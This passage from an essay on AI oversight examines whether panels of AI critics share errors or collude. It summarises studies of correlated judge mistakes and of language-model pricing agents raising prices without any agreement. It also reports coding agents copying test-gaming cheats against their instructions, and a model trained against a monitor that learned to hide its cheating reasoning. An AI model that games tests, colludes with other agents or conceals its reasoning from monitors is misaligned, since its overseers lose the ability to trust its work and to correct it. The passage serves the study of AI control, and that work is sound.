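Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth about this many independent ones:

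*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Kohli found a *φ* of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best judge alone. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. That is close to the 5 per cent blind spot in the example of the three critics, though people also disagree about many of these pairs.

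With the same correlation, the twenty critics in the earlier collusion calculation would be worth 2.4 independent ones, and adding more critics could never raise that above 2.6. These figures concern honest mistakes, so the staff can't use them to estimate how likely twenty critics are to keep a secret. They still matter for collusion, because a critic can't expose a scheme it doesn't notice.

The obvious remedy is to choose critics from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than people assume. They asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the answer is

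*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one analysis, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26. For two critics that each miss 10 per cent of bad designs, that would cut the share they both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. But if the critic from the other family misses 15 per cent, the share they both miss is 4.3 per cent, so the benefit is lost. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent by one method and raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent by another.

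They also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The staff could ask two critics whether valve A is stronger than valve B, and separately whether it is weaker. If both critics say yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. The check misses critics that consistently get the comparison backwards, so it gives only a minimum for shared errors.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

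Shared mistakes can defeat a system of checks even when every component does its best. Drexler's sceptics were more worried about collusion.

The clearest experiments on cooperation come from economics. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets with a few competing sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went. Fish and colleagues also found that concern about starting price wars contributed to the high prices and profits.

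An invented example shows why that concern can be enough. Two sellers each earn £10 a day at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns £16 that day, but then a price war begins and both earn £4 a day from then on. If a seller values each day's profit at *δ* times the previous day's, it does better to keep the price high when

10 / (1 − *δ*) > 16 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

which is true whenever *δ* is above one half. The sellers never need to exchange a message. They do need to see each other's prices and remember them. If both forgot everything overnight, undercutting would bring no retaliation and would always pay.

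This supports Drexler's list of conditions, which includes repeated rounds and visible actions. It also shows that some of his barriers can fail on their own, since prices rose even though the sellers competed for the same customers and communicated only through prices.

It is less clear that the agents were adversaries, because although they harmed customers, the sellers who deployed them would probably have been pleased. If the probe staff ran an auction in which proposers bid for computing time, the same behaviour would cost the staff money and count as collusion against them.

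### Cheating that spreads by example

Accidents can also spread from agent to agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit an honest attempt that failed, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

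Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose weights stayed the same throughout. Working alone, its agents cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, they could read their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

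Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but agents sometimes cheated without one. In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members that had an empty record and did not read it.

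Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer examine the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code still showed them a method that would pass the faulty test.

The reviewer almost never covered for the agents it was checking, even though it ran on the same model. This is encouraging for Drexler, because sceptics might have expected copies of one model to cover for each other. But the reviewer had nothing to gain from leniency, so the experiment shows only that copies don't collude automatically.

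Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

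Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. A single honest agent can therefore prevent much of the cheating, but whether Drexler's condition that one refusal ruins the scheme holds depends on when the refusal comes and whether anyone acts on it.

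Clearing the agents' memory helped too. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. This is good evidence for Drexler's advice to reset components between jobs.

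Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the set-up, since Vaid mentions another study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. But newer models clearly don't all behave alike, so the staff could look for ones that resist bad examples.

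### Telling an accident from a plan

Neither set of experiments tested the arrangement that Drexler recommends. The table compares the experiments with his conditions, using the simplest market, in which two sellers run on the same model.

| Condition that makes collusion easier | Pricing agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Yes, two are enough | Yes, each can cheat alone |
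| The scheme survives refusals | No, one undercutter can end it | Yes, others can go on cheating |
| Shared histories and objectives | Partly; same model, rival profits | Mostly; same model, same kind of task |
| Any system can contact any other | No, they see only prices | Partly; a shared record, chat or six neighbours |
| Repeated rounds with visible actions | Yes | Yes, in the experiments with several rounds |
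| Everyone knows how things stand | Largely, through past prices | Largely, through the record and its labels |

The coding agents met most of the conditions but didn't need them, because they were copying one another and each could cheat without help. The AI programmers that drew the wrong circle had never seen one another's work, but they shared a bias. In deliberate coordination, by contrast, each agent does its part expecting the others to do theirs. A group of agents is an adversary only if it coordinates in this way toward an aim that its operators would reject.

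The staff could use these differences to find out why several critics approved the same bad valve. They could first run the critics again without access to one another's verdicts. If the approvals stop, the critics were probably copying one another. If they continue, the staff could tell each critic that the others are about to report the valve. A critic that doesn't recognise the fault has no reason to change its mind, while a conspirator that believes the warning might give up the scheme. A very capable conspirator might recognise the test, so continued approval would be weaker evidence of an honest mistake than a reversal would be of a conspiracy.

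The pricing agents would probably react to such a test, since their prices depend on what they expect their rivals to do. That makes them the closest of these examples to deliberate coordination, although they were pursuing the profits their owners had asked for. None of these experiments found agents coordinating against their own operators, but the experiments also gave them little reason to. The results are therefore weak evidence about what more capable systems with their own aims would do.

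An accidental failure can become more like opposition if developers train against it carelessly. Vaid describes 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Training had produced a way past the monitor without the model having to search for one itself.

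The same thing could happen in the probe project without any conspiracy. If the staff train proposers on the critics' objections, they reward better designs but also faults that the critics can't see. The staff could keep a few critics out of training and use them only to check the results. But each time they retrained the proposers because of what those critics found, the critics would become a little less independent of the designs they check.
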